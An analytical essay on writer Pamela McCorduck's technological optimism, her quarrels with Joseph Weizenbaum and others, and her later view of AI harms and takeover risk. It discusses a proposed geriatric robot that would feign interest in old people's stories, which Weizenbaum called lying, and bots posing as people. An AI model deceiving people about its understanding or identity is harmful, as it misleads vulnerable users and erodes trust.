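# Pamela McCorduck's technological optimism and her treatment of the risks of AI

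## What did McCorduck mean by calling herself a technological optimist?

Pamela McCorduck (1940–2021) was an English-born American writer whose *Machines Who Think* (1979) was the first modern history of artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to build computers that can do things that require intelligence in humans. She trained in literature, befriended the field's founders, and wrote about their work for about forty years. She subtitled her 1985 book *The Universal Machine* "Confessions of a Technological Optimist". The phrase meant that she believed technology, and AI above all, brings more good than harm if people handle it wisely. Her critics thought this belief was naive or worse, and she came to have serious misgivings about it herself, but she never gave it up.

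McCorduck put her optimism most briefly in a late comment for the website Edge, which the Dayton Daily News reprinted in *Views on artificial intelligence*. For more than fifty years, she wrote, she had watched people declare AI impossible, then horrendous, then significant. Her own view was that humans had developed a new mind to live beside their own, and that "if we handle it wisely, it can bring immense benefits." Her optimism depended on that condition. She was betting that people could steer the technology and that enough of them would, and she complained that frightening forecasts read as though humans had no say in the matter.

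### From English literature to AI

In 1960 McCorduck was an English major at the University of California, Berkeley, paying her way by typing for the business school. She recalled in her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), that Herbert Simon's name turned up on reading lists for municipal administration, the theory of the firm and AI alike, and she concluded that business must be a very thin subject if one man had a hand in almost every textbook. Two of Simon's former doctoral students, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had recently come to teach at Berkeley. Feigenbaum hired her to help compile *Computers and Thought* (1963), a collection of early research papers. When she asked him what AI was, he told her it was computers doing things we would call intelligent if humans did them. She found the idea ludicrous. The computer she knew was in a basement, where people handed a stack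 of punch cards over a counter and got a printout back twenty-four hours later.

Her doubts faded slowly. In 1965 she followed Feigenbaum to Stanford as his assistant, and one day she had to show a visiting Soviet computer scientist, Andrei Yershov, a program called Doctor, which replied to users roughly as a therapist might. Yershov knew that no person was at the other end, but he began typing out his worries about his wife and children while McCorduck and a group of graduate students looked over his shoulder. She was mortified for him, and she thought the exchange was uncanny, a connection between a human mind and some other kind. But she never thought it was wicked, and she later quarreled mostly with people who thought it was.

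She said on her episode of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* that she had published two novels before she turned to the history of AI. For the history, she interviewed many of the early researchers. She regarded Simon, his collaborator Allen Newell, John McCarthy (who gave AI its name in 1956) and Marvin Minsky as the field's four founders. They were also her friends, which gave her access that no outsider had and an obvious stake in their reputation.

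### The two cultures

McCorduck heard C. P. Snow lecture at Berkeley the same autumn that she first encountered AI. Snow had trained as a chemist and physicist before becoming a well-known novelist. In a 1959 lecture at Cambridge, he had described literary intellectuals and scientists as two cultures that didn't understand each other. He said humanists had kept the word "intellectual" for themselves, while scientists thought humanists lacked foresight and cared oddly little about other people. Snow admitted that this was a caricature, though not an extreme one. He tested literary people by asking them to describe the second law of thermodynamics. The next day, McCorduck remembered, the teacher of her Virginia Woolf seminar shook his head and said he didn't know the first law.

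The lecture helped her understand her own ignorance of science and, later, her opponents. It also connects with her optimism. As a literature student she felt "thoroughly ground down" by the pessimism of postwar British, American and French writing. She knew about bad times, having been born during an air raid in the Blitz and made friends at Berkeley who had just fled Hungary after the failed revolution. But she was twenty, in love and living in California, and among the AI researchers she met people who said openly what she had been keeping to herself, that the future might be splendid.

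So McCorduck was hopeful before she had arguments for her hope. At that point she was still, in her own words, a friendly skeptic about AI, and she only gradually decided that its arrival was inevitable. This doesn't discredit her, and most people's pessimism probably developed in a similar way. But her account of how she became an optimist is not evidence that optimism is right.

### The Hellenic and the Hebraic view

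In the opening chapter of *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck argued that twentieth-century AI was only the latest and most successful case of a long Western tradition of trying to make artificial minds, both imagined in stories and built in brass. She divided attitudes to these attempts into two. The Hellenic view welcomes made minds as helpers. Her example is the golden tripods that the god Hephaestus builds in Homer's *Iliad*, which move about by themselves to wait on the other gods. The Hebraic view holds that making minds is dangerous and presumptuous, a trespass on work that belongs to God. Her example is the Second Commandment, which forbids graven images.

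McCorduck remained a Hellene. In the closing pages of her memoir, which the Computer History Museum republished as *The Future* (2020), she compared the search for AI to the innate human wish to fly and sided with what she by then called the Hellenistic tradition.

McCorduck argued against the Hebraic view mainly on the grounds that it was inconsistent. People have extended their eyesight with spectacles and microscopes, their legs with horses and aircraft, and their voices with writing and the telephone, and nobody accuses them of tempting fate. But when they try to extend their thinking, she observed, the same ambition becomes "illicit, sinister, blasphemous, hubristic." She also noticed that the people who called thinking machines sinful often called them impossible too.

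This is a fair criticism of anyone who objects to artificial minds as such, but it is much weaker against someone with a more practical worry. McCorduck's own account of intelligence, which she took from computer scientists, begins with a system that identifies a goal, learns, and then carries on autonomously in a changing environment. Spectacles and microscopes do none of this, and it is exactly what makes people nervous about AI. Someone can be wary of such a system without thinking it blasphemous. The Hebraic label covers both the religious objection and the practical worry, and it makes the practical worry look like a disguised form of the religious one.

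McCorduck wrote that she sympathized with the unease about AI, which she traced from the Ten Commandments through *Frankenstein* to the daily news. She added that every adult knows technology brings losses as well as gains, and that people were not yet far enough along with AI to weigh them. Her belief that the gains would prove larger was therefore a wager, and she seems to have known it. She spoke of taking the long view and of liking to imagine a better world with intelligent help in it.

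McCorduck's second argument, which she made repeatedly in talks and writing, was that the computer is "human thought made manifest." In *The Male Gaze*, a chapter of her memoir, she recalled being surprised that other humanists saw her curiosity about AI as "selling out to the machines" and suspected her of wanting to exchange machines for humans. She quoted the AI pioneer Oliver Selfridge, who asked how a machine could possibly substitute for him. She also made the argument in January 1986 at Santa Clara University, on a panel responding to Ashley Montagu, a popular anthropologist who held that technology had been dehumanizing people since the invention of agriculture. McCorduck replied that if this had been going on for ten thousand years, perhaps we should revise our idea of what being human is. She argued that tools are human thought in solid form, so meeting a computer means meeting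 another part of our own humanity, which can hardly dehumanize us.

The first half of that reply is good. The second half proves less than she wanted, because a thumbscrew is also human thought made manifest, and knowing that we made something doesn't show us what it will do to us. The argument also fits poorly with her other favourite description of AI, as a new and different mind. She stressed that the computer was ours when she wanted to calm people, and that it was something else when she wanted to excite them. In the memoir she looked forward to having smarter minds around and thought humans would endure, "but possibly not as the dominant species." Most people would not call that optimistic, but it was for McCorduck, because she hoped for more intelligence in the world and did not insist that it be human.

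Readers of *Machines Who Think* divided largely along the lines she had drawn. The physicist Philip Morrison praised it in *Scientific American* in 1980, and publicity for the 25th-anniversary edition quotes a 2004 review in *AI Magazine* that credited her with setting the template for most later histories of the field. But a 1984 article in *Christianity Today*, *If a machine learns to think, what will it have in mind?*, called her AI's "head cheerleader" for the general public and said she was delirious with happiness at the thought that man, as we have defined him, was obsolete. This is nearly a pure form of the Hebraic view, so her category fit at least one critic. In a 1988 journal entry, she blamed *Machines Who Think* for her "banishment" from the University of Pittsburgh, whose English department had been mostly indifferent to her.

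### *The Universal Machine*

McCorduck was briefly famous by the time she put "optimist" on the title page of *The Universal Machine*. *The Fifth Generation* (1983), which she wrote with Feigenbaum about Japan's national program to build AI computers, had become a best-seller in Japan and the United States. In one rude passage, she and Feigenbaum wrote that American intellectuals "live in a dream world" and had no idea what was happening in computing. The New York Review of Books quoted the passage back at the two writers. *The Universal Machine* continued this quarrel and widened the subject from AI to computers in general. McCorduck later described it as a series of connected essays about the worldwide impact of the computer.

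According to a 1985 Kirkus review, the book's central claim is that the computer is to the twentieth century what the printing press was to the fifteenth, and that it has changed how people think and act, mostly in subtle ways that add up. McCorduck called the computer "nothing less than a vehicle for inducing a change in behavior," and looked for that change in sport, art and public policy. One chapter describes how children were taught computer skills in Senegal, where few adults could read and reliable electricity was rare. In another, she visits a computer camp for adults trying to overcome their fear of computers.

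Senegal is the hardest of these cases for an optimist, which is probably why McCorduck chose it. If computers help only people who already have schools and power stations, most of the benefits will go to the rich countries that make them. The comparison with the printing press is easier to take seriously if a child in a country with little literacy can learn to use one. A project that teaches children shows that they can learn, but it doesn't settle who will pay for the machines or maintain them after the visitors leave. The reviewer found the chapter intriguing but did not say whether McCorduck considered these questions.

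The reviewer found McCorduck most alert to the drawbacks of AI on the subject of medicine. Computers were speeding up medical analyses, and she asked how far they should replace the custom of consulting fellow doctors, and how much extra expense the miracles of AI could justify. Both are real questions, but they concern a technology that works as intended and is used by people who mean well. Because her optimism depends on the technology being handled wisely, she also needs an answer for what happens when it fails or when someone uses it to hurt people.

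The one passage on war that a reviewer picked out from *The Universal Machine* (1985) is hopeful. With computers, McCorduck suggested, the superpowers "might just be able to sit down" and "model together." The United States and the Soviet Union were then pointing thousands of nuclear warheads at each other, and her idea was presumably that they would agree more readily if both could watch the consequences of their policies play out on a shared model. The reviewer, writing in the Los Angeles Times in October 1986, thought this gave microprocessors too grand a role. That seems right. A shared model could help two sides who disagree about what a policy would lead to, but it would help little when they understand each other well enough and want incompatible things. Both sides would also have to agree on the model's assumptions, which would itself take negotiation. Still, the passage shows how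 her optimism worked. She took a danger that came largely from human folly and asked whether more intelligence might reduce it. She did the same in 2019, when she wrote, only half joking, that intelligent overlords might save us from ourselves.

The same reviewer reported that McCorduck spent a good part of the book attacking the "pessimism and paranoia" of the humanities. She wanted to redefine the humanities as structures for grasping the natural world and for expressing and shaping our deepest longings, a definition broad enough to include a computer program. In one scene she asks a professor of classics why Greece was glorious, and the professor, unable to think of anything else as lasting, answers that it was written language. The Los Angeles Times reviewer took this as a sign that she valued individual achievement above cultural legacy, and called the book essentially libertarian. Another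 reading fits her other work better. Writing is a technology for extending the mind, and the computer is its latest relative. If even a classicist credits the glory of Greece to writing, then humanists who despise the computer are rejecting the same kind of technology that made their own subject possible.

Despite the complaint about the superpowers, the Los Angeles Times reviewer thought the book the best statement yet of "the humanism behind high-tech." The Kirkus reviewer was less enthusiastic, finding the examples interesting but the writing exasperating because it was chatty, full of rhetorical questions and flashbacks to McCorduck's childhood, and constantly announced what earlier chapters had said and later ones would say. McCorduck was stung by the review in *The New York Times*. By her account, a self-declared humanist who hated computers, and by extension hated her, "shellacked"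 the book, and readers missed deep points as a result. Kirkus's objections had nothing to do with hating computers, and a reader could share them and still agree with what she wrote about Senegal.

Her journals from these years record many such clashes. In September 1984 the chairman of Columbia's English department told her over lunch that his colleagues considered computers another passing fad, then asked what could be done about doctoral students who were at a disadvantage because they didn't know word processing. In December 1985 she surveyed contemporary American literature and decided that one could read much of it without learning that any technology besides the telephone and the internal combustion engine affected modern life. She had a point, because readers can't get a considered view of the computer, pessimistic or otherwise, from literature that ignores it.

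In her memoir, McCorduck asked herself whether her excitement had made her deaf to a deep, perhaps unconscious fear among humanists, and whether she should show them more compassion. Her answer was a flat no. She decided that they were not afraid, but were an aristocracy sure of its position and uninterested in news from the lower orders. Yet she also recorded that at a Columbia party in 1979 she met professors of French, history and philosophy who were eager to hear whether AI would affect their fields. Even where she was right about snobbery, it could explain only why some people refused to look at AI. It didn't apply to a critic like Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had looked at AI very closely and was alarmed.

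## How did she answer Joseph Weizenbaum's warnings?

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was thirteen when his Jewish family fled Nazi Germany. In the 1950s he helped General Electric develop a system that let banks process checks by machine, and in 1963 he joined MIT, where he wrote ELIZA, the ancestor of today's chatbots. David Berry's *The Limits of Computation* describes ELIZA as a simple program that scanned each typed sentence for keywords, gave some priority over others, and applied a rule that turned the user's own words into a reply. If someone wrote that everybody laughed at them, it might ask which person they were thinking of. Its best-known script, Doctor, imitated a therapist, because people accept a therapist who seems to know almost nothing about the world.

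People confided in the program anyway. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* recounts that in 1966 Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. McCorduck had been intrigued when Andrei Yershov confided in it at Stanford, but Weizenbaum was alarmed, and he published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976.

Weizenbaum argued that people must not give certain tasks to computers even if computers can do them. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), written after McCarthy had reviewed the book harshly, he pointed to a passage saying that he could see no limit to the intelligence a computer might in principle reach. But because a computer gets its knowledge of the world differently from a person, he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs. It might make legal or psychiatric judgments,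 even correct ones, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept." He particularly opposed machine therapists. Lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, he wrote, and he feared that patients treated by a computer would learn to think of themselves as objects.

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, reduced the book's argument to three steps in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The first is that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they have to leave out whatever nobody can put into words. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers work that calls for understanding and empathy. Buchanan objected that the moral premise is hard to apply. When people vote, for example, we want officials to treat them as anonymous. He added that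 anyone who pushed the argument to an extreme would have to prefer the worst human decision-maker to the best program.

### Was the book badly argued?

McCorduck devoted much of a chapter of *Machines Who Think*, "Can a Made-Up Mind Be Moral?", to Weizenbaum's book. Forty years later, in the "Dissenters" chapter of her memoir, she was blunter, describing the book as poorly argued, impressionistic, exaggerated and "just plain wrong."

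People who took the book seriously gave her some support on the first part of this. Buchanan complained about backbiting, digressions and vague language. He was most distressed by a passage in which Weizenbaum, using genetic engineering as the example, asked why anyone should have to explain a decision to stop dangerous research. Buchanan replied that the public can't make informed decisions if scientists won't give reasons. Even Christianity Today, which much preferred Weizenbaum to McCorduck, found his solutions unsatisfactory. But Buchanan also thought the book raised questions all scientists had to answer for themselves, which McCorduck was less willing to grant.

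McCorduck was angry about Weizenbaum's portrait of AI researchers as narrow people. She pointed out that Simon loved music, painting and languages, Minsky composed music, and McCarthy explored the counterculture and took risky political stands. She knew these men well, and her examples would be enough to refute a charge that they were philistines. But Weizenbaum told McCarthy that his main point was that no single way of seeing the world, whether scientific, religious or computational, is enough to understand it. Her examples don't answer that point, because a man who loves chamber music can still believe that a program would make a good psychiatrist.

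The argument that AI could bring about another Holocaust offended her most. She answered that the most repressive societies of the time, China and the Soviet Union, relied on ballpoint pens and guns. This shows that tyrants can manage without computers, but not that computers wouldn't help them, since a secret police force can read only a limited number of letters by hand.

Buchanan had a more useful reply to another of Weizenbaum's fears, that managers and doctors would stop feeling responsible for decisions that a program made. He wanted programs that could show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions, and he wanted managers to understand the programs well enough to overrule them.

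### Explaining critics by their motives

McCorduck also had a theory about why Weizenbaum had written the book. In *Machines Who Think*, she suggested that his rise as the field's moral critic might have something to do with the decline of his own research. On November 9, 1979, soon after *Machines Who Think* was published, he telephoned her from Berlin. By her account, he spent most of the forty-minute call on small errors and also complained that she had posed as neutral when she was plainly a partisan. She said she had begun as neutral and the audacity of the project had excited her. He then asked who had told her he would have given his right arm to do a certain piece of AI work. She refused to say. She told him she believed her explanation and asked if it was untrue, and he didn't reply.

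Silence on the telephone is poor evidence, and the dates don't fit her theory well. MIT had made Weizenbaum a full professor by 1970, six years before the book. In 1962, before he arrived there, he published an article on how to make a computer appear intelligent, in which he wrote that anyone who writes such a program sets out to fool some observers for some time. So he was thinking about how machines deceive people before his MIT career could have disappointed him. But Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, later told McCorduck that Weizenbaum's research had gone nowhere and that Weizenbaum knew it.

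McCarthy had offered a similar explanation in 1976, warning outsiders that fights over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind the book. Weizenbaum called such tactics "simply indecent."

I think questions about motive are sometimes fair, and McCorduck had a reason for raising them. Many of Weizenbaum's readers knew little about computers and trusted him because he was an insider, so his motives mattered. But his case against machine therapists didn't depend on that trust. He argued that patients who talk to a machine come to see themselves as objects, and his disappointments have no bearing on whether that is true.

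She called the general version of this explanation the Wicked Queen syndrome, after the fairy-tale queen who questions her mirror. She thought AI's critics needed to hear that humans were still the smartest of all. On the website Edge, McCorduck similarly traced doubts about thinking machines to a generation of Western intellectuals who took their identity mainly from their intelligence.

Her favorite example was Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who had been attacking AI since the early 1960s and wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). At a panel in May 1976, she compared philosophers who denied that machines could think with nineteenth-century doctors who had denied that women could. The audience laughed, and Dreyfus was furious. When she interviewed him that July and asked why AI researchers made him so angry, he suggested that he might be attacking an excessive rationality he disliked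 in himself. In *Machines Who Think*, she presented him as someone so committed to his position that he found only what he expected to find, though she acknowledged that scientists with the opposite commitment do the same.

McCorduck didn't need this psychology to answer Dreyfus, because he made claims about what computers couldn't do, and people could test them. In 2004 Dreyfus called in to a radio program to announce gleefully that the best entrant in a race for driverless cars had covered only 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course. Several cars finished the next year's race. Weizenbaum's claim was about what computers ought not to do, so a test like this couldn't refute it. The Wicked Queen doesn't fit him anyway, since he was prepared to believe that computers might reach any level of intelligence.

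### *The Fifth Generation*

In the spring of 1982 Feigenbaum told McCorduck that the Japanese government was putting large resources into AI. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry had pressed eight electronics companies into a ten-year project to build computers that would draw very fast inferences from masses of stored knowledge and understand speech and writing. The two wrote *The Fifth Generation* (1983) to alert Americans, and urged the United States to respond on the scale of the Moon landing. Neil Birss, a newspaper reviewer, called it "a call to arms" in *Computers that think in Japanese?*

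They also described how people might live with such machines. They imagined a newspaper that its reader would train by telling it which subjects mattered, which sources to trust and which dissenting opinions to include. It could also learn from what the reader browsed. If something made the reader angry, the newspaper might list groups that had organized for or against it.

Another was the geriatric robot, which McCorduck included partly for comic relief and partly because Japan's population was aging. She wrote that it would bathe old people, feed them and wheel them into the sun, but that the best thing about it was that it listened. It would ask to hear again how wonderful or dreadful their children were, "and it means it." It would never get bored or hope to inherit. Feigenbaum had doubts about the passage and an editor cut it, but McCorduck put it back.

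The book also had a six-page chapter on defense. Feigenbaum and McCorduck praised the Pentagon's research agency for betting taxpayers' money on AI, and marveled that Israel had recently shot down seventy-nine Syrian aircraft without losing one. They wrote that humans had managed that battle, but computers would manage future ones. They expected intelligent weapons to save money, because an army that could hit its targets precisely would need fewer weapons.

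### The review and the reply

Weizenbaum reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books on October 27, 1983. He opened by quizzing readers on a passage that warned intellectuals they would become irrelevant if they ignored the computer. He replaced the mention of the computer with "XXX" and asked who had said it. He suggested that the speaker could have been Goebbels at the book burning of 1933 if "XXX" stood for "national socialism," or Marx, Pinochet or Stalin if it stood for the ideas of a great leader.

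Feigenbaum and McCorduck traded letters with Weizenbaum in the December 8 issue. They addressed him as their old pal, called him "the Torquemada of computing," and proposed filling the blank in the quiz with "reading and writing" instead. This substitution was their best point. Nobody can be much of an intellectual without reading and writing, and saying so does not make a person a Nazi, so the quiz proved very little. They added that much of the world's wickedness depends on the written word, and suggested that readers consider whether to give it up.

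They also joked that it was an honor to be compared with Goebbels and Stalin. In her memoir, McCorduck remembered the names as Mussolini, Hitler and Pinochet, but of those three only Pinochet was in the review. She protested that she and Feigenbaum hadn't jailed or tortured anybody. Weizenbaum had compared only their rhetoric with that of dictators, but it was still an extreme way to begin a book review, and her resentment was justified.

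In the memoir chapter "Stragglers from the Wreck of Time," McCorduck wrote that the geriatric robot was Weizenbaum's biggest outrage, and that he had thundered that only people must look after people. In his review in The New York Review of Books, he quoted her passage about the robot at length but commented on it directly in only about one sentence. He complained that the machine would systematically lie to old people by telling them it understood and enjoyed their stories. He did not say that only people may care for them. The closest statement in the review is a line from McCorduck's own passage, in which she admits that human caretakers ought to be doing all this.

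In 1983 Feigenbaum and McCorduck replied that the geriatric robot was an obvious parody. Weizenbaum answered that this didn't help, because somebody would build it and because it fitted naturally into the world the rest of the book described. McCorduck's memoir shows he was right. In it she reports on Nursebot Pearl, a four-foot robot that reminded nursing home residents to take their medicine, and on robots at the University of Southern California that coached stroke patients through their exercises. By then she was in her seventies and wanted a geriatric robot herself, and she called the idea both a joke and a proposal that AI do something useful.

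Her serious defense in the memoir was that there would not be enough human carers. By 2030, she wrote, a fifth of the American population would be elderly and one in two working adults would be looking after someone informally. She compared this with the demand for telephone operators in the 1950s, which would have taken up half the population if the Bell System hadn't invented automatic switching. She also suspected that when people said somebody should look after the old, they meant some woman should. A robot that lifts patients safely and protects nurses' backs is clearly a benefit, and I find her argument a strong answer to anyone who wants humans to do all the caring.

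But it doesn't answer the charge of lying. Pearl could remind people about their pills without pretending to be fascinated by their grandchildren. The stroke robots are a harder case because they work partly by encouraging patients, who readily treat them as if they had minds. Weizenbaum would presumably have asked what the patients believed about the robots. McCorduck found the sham affection funny in 1983 and never properly considered whether it wronged anyone.

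McCorduck only partly answered Weizenbaum's worry about human contact. The book had welcomed exchanges of knowledge free of "the prejudices that often attend face-to-face interaction," and cited English studies in which many patients were more candid with a terminal than with a doctor. Weizenbaum asked why doctors and teachers compared badly with computers, and whether people might fix that before bringing the computers in. McCorduck had watched her friends struggle with home helpers who stared at their phones or wanted the television on all day. She noted that agencies paid these helpers barely more than the minimum wage and charged at least twice as much. These pay practices look like the kind of cause Weizenbaum wanted people to find. Better pay might produce better carers, though it would not produce enough of them for an aging country.

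She did not address his other objections in either the letter or the memoir's account of the review. Weizenbaum had pointed out that a newspaper able to identify what angered its reader could just as readily inform the police. He had also written at length about weapons, complaining that the two writers promised compelling reasons other than defense for an American project and then gave none in the next forty pages. He wanted students to know that their work would very probably be put to military use. His concern extended beyond the review. Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) credits him with helping to found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and with a commitment to general disarmament.

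She also did not address his complaints about scholarship. The book sorted arguments against machine intelligence into four kinds but named only one person who had made them, the computer pioneer John von Neumann. His last published writing was supposedly a long argument that computers would never be intelligent. Weizenbaum said that as far as he knew no such document existed, and when the reply did not address this, he asked about it again. The omission of names is odd, because McCorduck had devoted whole chapters to named critics four years earlier.

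Weizenbaum was rude, but his forecast for the Japanese project was fairly accurate. He expected some remarkable hardware, nothing radically ahead of American designs, and little success with judgment or understanding. McCorduck herself later reported that the project met its original performance goals for its specialized machines but dropped its language goals and did little for AI as such. Weizenbaum also called it absurd to hope that machines would handle the whole range of problems that humans do, and that claim has held up much less well.

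McCorduck and Weizenbaum met again over coffee in 1984, at the Ars Electronica festival in Linz, Austria. When he brought up the Holocaust, she told him that her husband had escaped Germany three years after he had and had lost every aunt, uncle and cousin, and she asked what entitled him to be so condescending. By her account, his face crumpled and he could only repeat "Well." She thought she was watching a psychological collapse. After Weizenbaum's death, a contributor to Edge wrote that history would remember him as the clearest thinker about the philosophy of computation. McCorduck's rebuke was a fair response to a man who claimed special moral authority from his past, but it wasn't evidence about what computers would do.

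### Misuse as a human failure

A day or so later Weizenbaum gave a speech in which he reminded the audience that the German military used computers. A young artist next to McCorduck muttered that it used knives and forks too. McCorduck enjoyed the remark, which resembles her own view of misuse. But computers are a weaker fit for that comparison, because Feigenbaum and McCorduck had argued that the Defense Department needed the power to shape computing for its weapons, and no one had argued this about cutlery.

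In "Dissenters" she conceded that Weizenbaum had correctly foreseen the techniques that companies and governments use to track people on a massive scale. She called this a human failure, "enabled by, but not the fault of, AI." She argued that earlier revolutions in farming, industry and science had also done harm, but that nearly everyone agrees the benefits were greater.

Weizenbaum could have agreed that AI was not at fault, because his warnings had always been about people. In 1976 he predicted that governments and other large organizations would use automatic speech recognition for snooping. He noted that the National Security Agency already used computers to sort through cables and telex messages, and argued that only computers' inability to follow speech kept it from doing the same with telephone calls. When someone can predict a failure this precisely, it counts as a consequence of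 building the machine, whoever is to blame. An engineer who knows that drivers will speed on a straight road through a village has to take that into account, even though speeding is the drivers' fault. McCorduck's optimism depended on people handling AI wisely, and by calling mass tracking a human failure she admitted that in this case they hadn't.

Her position is stronger on what anyone should have done about it. She describes a lecture in China in 2012 at which the head of Microsoft Research spoke English while software transcribed his words with about seven percent errors, translated them, and repeated them in Mandarin in a simulation of his voice. He told her that some of the audience wept with joy. The same speech recognition can pick words out of a tapped telephone call. A hospital can decline to use a machine therapist, but refusing to develop speech recognition because of wiretapping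 would have meant giving up the translator too. Buchanan had seen this problem in 1976. Weizenbaum wanted researchers to renounce projects with irreversible side effects that they couldn't entirely foresee, and Buchanan thought this would rule out almost anything interesting enough to use in the next century.

If people can't sensibly refuse the technology, they have to control its use. McCorduck wrote that humans must take responsibility and were beginning to. She did not explain in that chapter how anyone would get an intelligence agency to take responsibility.

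## Which dangers did she accept by 2019, and how likely did she think them?

By the time McCorduck finished her memoir, the mass tracking that Weizenbaum had foreseen was one of several AI harms she treated as established facts. She called the subjugation or destruction of humanity by machines "possible, if unlikely," and added that both seemed remote to her. When people asked for her greatest worry, she said it was "what we aren't smart enough even to imagine." She gave no numerical estimates, so readers have to infer her ranking from her adjectives and how much space she gave each danger.

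### The harms she could already see

In the memoir's closing chapter, McCorduck wrote that people already had "a bitter taste of the dark side of AI." She cited Russian bots that had posed as people and interfered in the 2016 American elections, and phones and social media apps that recorded their users' lives in embarrassing detail. She was angriest at Facebook, whose managers, by her account, let outsiders manipulate voters and then hid what they knew until journalists forced them to disclose it.

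When several doctors could name a condition McCorduck had but not cure it, she considered giving her medical records to a Silicon Valley firm that claimed to search millions of papers for remedies. She decided against it because she no longer trusted the industry. Bad handling of AI had kept her from a possible benefit of AI, a kind of loss that lists of dangers usually leave out. She called privacy policy "our tryout" for governing AI in general. She expected the first two attempts to go wrong and each version to be somewhat better than the one before.

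McCorduck gave China a chapter of its own. Freedom House, an American group that monitors democracy around the world, had reported in November 2018 that thirty-eight countries had installed large-scale telecommunications equipment from Chinese companies. The equipment let those governments track their citizens and let China spy on the governments. China also trained foreign officials to control dissent and manipulate opinion online. McCorduck acknowledged that Western governments used surveillance too, but civil liberties groups there could take them to court. In a 2019 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 20*), she agreed with her host that China might use AI to build a dictatorship more pervasive than anything Orwell had imagined. She knew from experience what the Chinese government could do, because she and her husband had been in Beijing during the Tiananmen Square massacre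 in 1989.

Her evidence on China was uneven. Early in the chapter she stated as fact that a Chinese-designed chip had let China hack major Western organizations. Several pages later she described what seems to be the same affair as controversial, and noted that Apple and Amazon said the story was wrong.

China also influenced her view of weapons. She shared the revulsion of Google employees who didn't want their work used to hurt people. But she had been born during the Blitz, while strangers risked their lives to protect her, and she felt she couldn't honestly be a pacifist. She told Rutt that she wanted the smartest people and machines on her side. Her position is consistent, but it adds to the danger, because Chinese researchers can reason the same way. She wondered whether the threat of mutual destruction might keep the peace in cyberwar, as it perhaps had with nuclear weapons, and left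 the question open.

Bias was the danger that most clearly showed her she had been wrong. She had imagined that AI would reason without sexism or other bigotry, and she admitted in "The Male Gaze" that she had hidden this hope even from herself. "How wrong I was," she wrote. Programmers decide how to label images and how much weight to give each fact. The programs learn from thousands or millions of past human decisions about loans, jobs or prison sentences, and they repeat any prejudice in them. She cited a 2019 New York University study that found women were only 18 percent of authors at leading AI conferences, 15 percent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 percent at Google.

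McCorduck wrote that, despite her "present deep misgivings," she was thrilled and grateful to have witnessed the field's history.

She also worried about software that nobody fully understands. An autonomous car may need millions of lines of code, and she asked who would notice when one segment went wrong. One such car had killed a woman pushing a bicycle with shopping bags hanging from its handles, a sight its designers apparently hadn't anticipated. She cited Mary Shaw, a software expert at Carnegie Mellon, who argued that the industry was moving too quickly from cars that assist a driver to cars that need no oversight. McCorduck also reported that a testing program called DeepXplore had found thousands of errors, some fatal, in fifteen advanced neural networks, including some for self-driving cars. This worry was close to the alarm she mocked elsewhere, because engineers who can't predict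 how a car will respond to a bicycle have even less reason to be confident about a much more capable system.

She was least decided about jobs. Her argument from earlier revolutions suggested that people would end up better off, but she granted that this time they might end up worse off. Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher and investor in Beijing, had persuaded her that the danger was serious. He pointed out that worker productivity had risen for thirty years without a matching rise in wages or employment, and he expected AI to replace both manual and office work faster than it created new jobs. She answered by separating jobs from tasks. A friend had come back from a dental clinic in rural Guatemala with watercolors of the rotten teeth that volunteers pulled from children's mouths, which reminded McCorduck that there would always be useful things to do. This answer doesn't explain who would pay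 people to do them, and she observed that the American government was hostile to compensating people who lost their jobs to automation.

She thought the main obstacles and threats were political and commercial rather than scientific. That description fits most of the harms on her list, but not the car's failure to respond correctly to the bicycle.

### Why she thought catastrophe unlikely

McCorduck relied heavily on others for her view of the larger dangers. In 2015 the website Edge put its annual question to a large group of writers and scientists, asking what they thought about machines that think. In her reply, *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event*, McCorduck (2015) wrote that no technology of this size arrives without "disadvantages, even perils." But she assured readers that experts had already begun to measure these perils and address them through AI100,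 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford. In December 2014, Eric Horvitz, a leading AI researcher at Microsoft, and his wife Mary had announced the gift that founded it.

AI100 grew out of a panel of AI researchers that Horvitz convened in 2008, when he was president of the field's main professional association, to consider the long-term effects of their work. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panelists were skeptical of an "intelligence explosion," in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and of a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. The panelists still wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems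 might do. They also suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely.

McCorduck summarized these conclusions accurately, but they only weakly support an estimate. The interim report contains no probabilities and almost no argument for the panelists' skepticism. Some panelists also wanted to define "intelligence explosion" better, and the chairs expected such technical work to show how likely one was. Without a clear definition, it's hard to know that an intelligence explosion is improbable. The panelists may also have been influenced by the state of their field, whose progress AI scientists at the time openly described as somewhat disappointing.

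In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman told colleagues that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds and that progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. Much of this came from deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Selman noted that the field hadn't predicted its success and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. McCorduck published her account of the 2009 panel ten years after it met, but she doesn't mention that Selman, its co-chair, had changed his mind.

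Her other main authority was *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Its panel of seventeen experts found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind." The panel wrote that nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, and that nobody was likely to do so soon. It also wrote that there was no general-purpose AI and that each application typically took years of specialized research. McCorduck wrote that general intelligence was "very distant on the horizon" and that the panel's measured tone might comfort the anxious.

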